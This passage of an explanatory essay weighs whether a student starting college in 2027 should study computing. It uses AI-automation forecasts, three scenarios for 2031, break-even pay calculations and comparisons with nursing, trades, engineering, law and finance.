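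In July he advised people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). This is sensible for a working engineer, who can change tasks within a job, but harder for an 18-year-old to follow, because the bottleneck may move during a four-year degree.

The forecast that the 2022 review relied on has held up so far. It was for growth of 22 per cent in ten years, or about 2 per cent a year, and the number of developers rose slightly faster than that, by about 8 per cent between 2022 and 2025. But the review was much too optimistic about how easy it would be to enter the field. Hilton published it just as technology vacancies were peaking, and a reader who finished a bootcamp at the end of that year would have faced a far worse job market than the one he described. The slump began before ChatGPT,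 so a better forecast of AI would not have prevented the mistake.

80,000 Hours has less to gain from its advice than a software company or a university, but it wants readers to work on problems such as AI safety. This partly explains why its list of specialist skills includes machine learning, information security and AI hardware. It acknowledges that people with other views about what matters would choose different skills. Todd was also promoting a new book during the May interview. A student whose priority is a secure income will probably get more from the four tests than from the list.

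### Parents, colleagues and official guidance

Most students probably hear more from parents and teachers than from chief executives, and the surveys that 80,000 Hours collected suggest that many of these adults are worried. In 2023, 49 per cent of the 31,000 people Microsoft surveyed feared that AI would replace their jobs. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll that year, 75 per cent expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs. In 2025, 52 per cent of American workers told the Pew Research Center that they were worried about how AI would affect the workplace, though not necessarily because they feared losing their jobs. The questions were about work in general, so the answers measure the mood in which families discuss careers, not what parents or school counsellors recommend about technology.

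Official careers information is more optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which doesn't sell courses or software, still expects the number of American developers to grow by 10 per cent by 2035. This is the best official estimate a counsellor can give a 17-year-old, but it covers developers of every age, so it is a poor guide to a beginner's chances.

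## How should someone choosing today weigh the risks?

Students should compare computing with whatever they would otherwise do, because the alternative usually matters more than the forecast for computing jobs. An American who likes programming and would otherwise take an average degree has good reason to choose computing, even if AI halves the chance of finding a job in the field. Someone who would be just as happy in mechanical engineering or nursing has much less reason. An 18-year-old who starts a degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031, and forecasters disagree about whether most office jobs will still exist by then.

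### Three scenarios for 2031

If AI changes work gradually, companies will take years to reorganise around it, and a graduate in 2031 will find a market much like today's. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out that steam power and electricity took decades to change how people worked, though they also think the labour market has recently begun to change faster. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects no lasting mass unemployment. He thinks change will take years or decades overall but sometimes happen quickly in a single occupation. Software is an obvious candidate for quick change, so his outlook is less reassuring for a programmer than for the average worker.

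AI could also automate most coding but leave people most other office work, which is harder to specify and check. Forecasts on the website Metaculus are consistent with a mild version of this, with 4.5 per cent fewer software developers but 3.8 per cent more engineers and 3 per cent more financial specialists. The official projection, however, is for 10 per cent more developers by 2035.

In the most extreme scenario, AI automates most office work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, the year before this student graduates. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcaster, had put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues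 that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and has results a computer can check. He thinks that once AI can do that research, many years of progress will happen in one year.

Two weeks later Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50. They disagree about whether AI researchers could keep making large gains with a fixed supply of computer chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give a 2031 graduate about nine years of work. Even Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work.

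The most systematic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030, defined partly by software work. The probabilities below come from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the figure for slow progress is 100% minus the other two.

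| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software work AI can do by 2030 | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Almost all five-day freelance jobs | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median forecast of US unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Closest scenario for a graduate | Gradual change | Most coding automated | Most office work automated |

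The match in the last row is loose because the survey describes what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not what companies will have adopted. Economists expect adoption to lag. They forecast that white-collar jobs will rise from 20.4 per cent of the labour force in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2030, and stay at about 20 or 21 per cent even after rapid progress. The expert forecasters expect rapid progress to reduce the share to 16 per cent by 2050. Most of the disagreement in the survey is about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it will arrive.

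The survey closed before most of this year's advances in coding. The best models can already complete half of the METR test tasks that take people 27 hours, though they do much worse on real work. The survey's 39 per cent for slow progress is therefore probably too high now, at least for software.

A recession could also make 2031 a bad year to graduate. In a survey of macroeconomists on 30 November, the most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending (Econbrowser, 2026, *FT-Booth Survey*). Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Computing graduates would be more exposed than most because a fall in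 AI spending would hit technology companies first.

### The break-even chance

Suppose computing pays C a year if the graduate finds a relevant job and F if not, and the alternative pays A. If p is the chance of finding a relevant job, computing pays p × C + (1 − p) × F on average. That is more than A when:

p > (A − F) ÷ (C − F)

For example, if C is $85,000, F is $45,000 and A is $60,000, the threshold is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5 per cent. A student whose chance of getting a relevant job is higher than that would earn more on average from computing.

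The New York Fed's pay data lead to a similar threshold. Young computer science graduates earn a median of $87,000, compared with $58,000 for graduates of all majors. A reasonable stand-in for F is the roughly $42,000 that graduates of the lowest-paid majors earned in an earlier edition of the data, which NewsNation's *Picking a college major?* (2025) reproduces. The threshold is then (58 − 42) ÷ (87 − 42), or 36 per cent.

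These figures probably make computing look slightly worse than it is. The New York Fed calculates its medians from full-time workers with only a bachelor's degree, including those working outside their field, so pay in a relevant job is probably above $87,000. Many computing graduates who don't get software jobs also earn more than $42,000.

About 75 per cent of young computer science graduates were in graduate-level jobs in 2024, though not all of those jobs were in computing. That share would have to halve before an average degree paid more. Junior software hiring fell by an estimated 40 per cent at companies that adopted Copilot. If the share of computer science graduates in graduate-level jobs fell by as much, it would be 45 per cent, and a computing degree would still pay more than an average one.

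The same calculation works for all three scenarios. The table uses the pay figures above and a 65 per cent chance of a relevant job if change is gradual, 30 per cent if AI automates most coding and 10 per cent if it automates most office work. These chances are guesses, as are the pay figures of $50,000 for an average degree after office work is automated and $65,000 for a hands-on job, such as nursing, that AI barely affects.

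| Average starting pay | Gradual change | Most coding automated | Most office work automated | Weighted by the economists' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing degree | $71,250 | $55,500 | $46,500 | $60,400 |
| Average degree | $58,000 | $58,000 | $50,000 | $56,900 |
| Hands-on job | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |

Computing is a better choice than the average degree if the chance of gradual change is above about one in five, because it does much better in that scenario and only slightly worse in the others. It is a better choice than the hands-on job only if that chance is above 60 to 75 per cent. Two students who agree about AI could therefore be right to choose differently if their alternatives to computing differ.

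If AI automates most office work before 2031, the choice between computing and another office career will hardly matter, so students choosing between them should give more weight to slower scenarios. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion for people who want their work to do good. He thinks most college students should plan as if AI that can do almost any job will arrive in the early 2030s or somewhat later, because students can do little before they graduate.

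### Health care, trades, engineering, law and finance

The table shows Metaculus's forecasts of changes in employment and Encoura's scores, out of ten, for young graduates' pay. The training times are typical for the United States.

| Path | Forecast change in jobs | Early pay score | Training | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | −4.5% | 10 | 4 years | Very high |
| Nursing | +13.2% | 8 | 2 to 4 years | Low |
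| Construction trades | +6.4% | – | About 4 years, paid | Low until robots improve |
| Engineering | +3.8% | 9 to 10 | 4 years | Mixed |
| Law | −12.7% | – | 7 years | High |
| Accounting and finance | +3% | 8 (accounting) | 4 to 5 years | High |

These forecasts are better for comparing occupations than for predicting how many jobs each will have. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, notes that official occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have predicted little better than extending past trends. It also cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, though most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

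**Health care** has the strongest demand, and an ageing population drives it whatever happens to AI. BLS expects jobs for health practitioners and technicians to grow 8.0 per cent by 2035. Jobs for nurse practitioners, who need a graduate degree, are expected to grow 41 per cent, the fastest of any occupation. It expects health support jobs to grow 13.3 per cent, but many pay poorly. The investment firm Apollo (2026) compared studies of AI exposure and found registered nurses less exposed than lawyers and accountants. It also found that studies disagree more about occupations with higher average exposure.

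The drawback for nurses is slow pay growth. Nursing is among the 15 best-paid majors early in a career but not by mid-career, whereas computer science remains on the list (Wally Boston). Nurses also have to be willing to work nights and care for very sick people, and a student who chooses nursing only to avoid AI may not stay in the job.

**Skilled trades** may be less safe from AI than they look. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected skilled trade and industrial work to shrink to 11 per cent of the labour force by 2050, or to 8 per cent if AI progresses rapidly. The category includes factory machine operators, so the forecast is not specific to plumbers or electricians, but it suggests that robots could take over more manual work within the career of someone starting now. For now, demand for some trades is strong. 80,000 Hours reports that electricians in Virginia, where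 companies are building many data centres, earn 37 per cent above the national average.

Todd advises against becoming a plumber to escape AI, mainly because office work pays more, though he also doubts that plumbing passes most of his tests for a valuable skill. Whether he is right depends on how fast the pay gap closes. Suppose a plumber earns $55,000 in 2031 and a graduate in a relevant computing job earns $87,000. If the plumber's pay rises 1 per cent a year and the graduate's falls 1 per cent, their pay will be equal after about 23 years, and by then the graduate will have earned about $365,000 more in total. If both rates are 3 per cent, their pay will be equal in under eight years, and the graduate's total lead will be only about $120,000.

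That calculation starts in 2031, after the plumber would have earned $160,000 from four years of apprentice pay at $40,000 a year while the student was paying tuition. The graduate would catch up in about six years at the slower rate and never at the faster one. Todd's argument therefore holds in the gradual scenario but fails if office pay falls quickly.

**Engineering** is the closest alternative to computing. Engineering graduates start on more than $80,000, according to the College Board, which runs the SAT. If nine in ten found relevant work at $80,000 and the rest earned $42,000, they would average $76,200. For computing graduates to average more, their chance of finding a relevant job would have to exceed 76 per cent, about what it was in 2024. AI can speed up much of an engineer's desk work, but people still have to build and test bridges and pumps. Engineers who learn to program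 can also apply for many software jobs, so the degree is a good hedge for a student who enjoys both fields.

**Law and finance** share computing's main weakness: beginners do routine work that AI can do well. 80,000 Hours warns against training as a lawyer, accountant or financial analyst without thinking hard about AI. A commenter on Metaculus expects finance to lose the junior jobs where its senior staff start out. Another suggests that lawyers may be able to protect themselves through legislation, but protecting current lawyers doesn't oblige firms to hire new ones. Someone who starts college in 2027 would qualify as a lawyer in about 2034, risking three more years of study than a computing student.

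### Debt, aptitude and the option to switch

The threshold varies widely with a student's circumstances. The table changes one figure at a time from the New York Fed example.

| Circumstance | Chance of a relevant job needed |
|---|---|
| Would otherwise take an average degree ($58,000) | 36% |
| Would otherwise study philosophy ($52,000) | 22% |
| Must borrow $60,000 more than for the alternative | 53% |
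| Has a second skill that would pay $55,000 | 9% |
| AI cuts pay in computing jobs to $75,000 | 48% |

The $60,000 loan costs about $8,000 a year over ten years at 6 per cent interest, whether or not the graduate finds a relevant job. Starting at a two-year college or choosing a cheaper university can therefore improve the odds as much as a better forecast would. The formula also gives equal weight to a gain and a loss of the same size. That is reasonable for a student whose family could support a year of job-hunting, but a student who must start repaying loans within months needs a higher chance than the one in the table.

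A fallback skill reduces the risk most. Someone who combines computing with accounting or biology, or who has experience in a family business, loses much less if they don't get a software job. The fallback is worth less if AI automates that work too, which is a reason to choose one that involves working with people or equipment.

Pay in computing jobs could fall even if the jobs remain. In an economic model by Althoff and Reichardt, AI raises average wages by 24 per cent but narrows the pay gap between workers, because it simplifies jobs and lets less skilled people compete for them. That would be good for workers in general, but it would weaken the main financial reason to study computing.

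A student's aptitude changes their own chance but not the threshold. The 75 per cent is an average, and a strong programmer at 17 may have a chance well above it. Employers with hundreds of applicants for each post will favour those who have already built something people use. Someone who dislikes debugging and is choosing computing for the salary probably has a below-average chance, and would also be competing with people who enjoy the work.

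Students can switch degrees, which makes computing less risky than a single calculation suggests. A student who takes mathematics, programming and an introductory engineering or science course in the first year can wait until 2028 to commit, when it will be clearer whether Patel's or Erdil's forecast is better. Switching becomes expensive in the third year, when most courses no longer count towards another degree. Mathematics and statistics carry over to more subjects than a course in one programming tool. A student should also check whether the university admits students to engineering or nursing after the first year, because places are often limited.

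### Fading pay premiums and the case for entering sooner

Starting pay overstates computing's advantage over a whole career. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that the pay premium for graduates of technical subjects such as computer science and engineering is highest at the start and then shrinks quickly. Employers keep asking for new skills, so some of what these graduates learned at college loses its value, and younger graduates arrive with newer training. Their data predate coding agents, which could make particular tools obsolete even faster.

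The New York Fed's figures show the same tendency. Computer science graduates aged 35 to 45 earn $120,000, 38 per cent more than younger ones. In the earlier edition, older anthropology graduates earned $70,000, 67 per cent more than the $42,000 earned by younger ones. Computing graduates are still well ahead in dollars, but their lead falls from about 107 per cent among younger graduates to 71 per cent among older ones. These figures compare different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers.

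If AI shortens careers, advantages that come early are worth more. The College Board estimates that the typical graduate recovers the cost of a degree by their mid-30s, or about 2044 for someone who starts college in 2027. That is four years after Erdil's median date for full automation. Computing graduates usually recover the cost sooner because they earn more, if they find work.

The case for entering sooner is that a student who finishes in three years, or works part-time as a developer while studying, gains experience before AI agents improve further and has more years at current pay. 80,000 Hours similarly calls eight years of medical school much riskier than it used to be. By the same reasoning, a master's degree taken only to wait out a bad job market is a poor choice if office work is close to automation, though research jobs in computing usually require one.

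Graduating early is also risky, since finishing in 2030 instead of 2031 could mean competing with more of the large classes that enrolled before the decline. Dropping out for a job is riskier still, because a laid-off 20-year-old without a degree would have few ways back into the industry. A paid internship avoids most of these problems, because the student earns money and experience without giving up the degree. For someone starting in 2027, internships in the summers of 2028 to 2030 may be worth more than graduating early.
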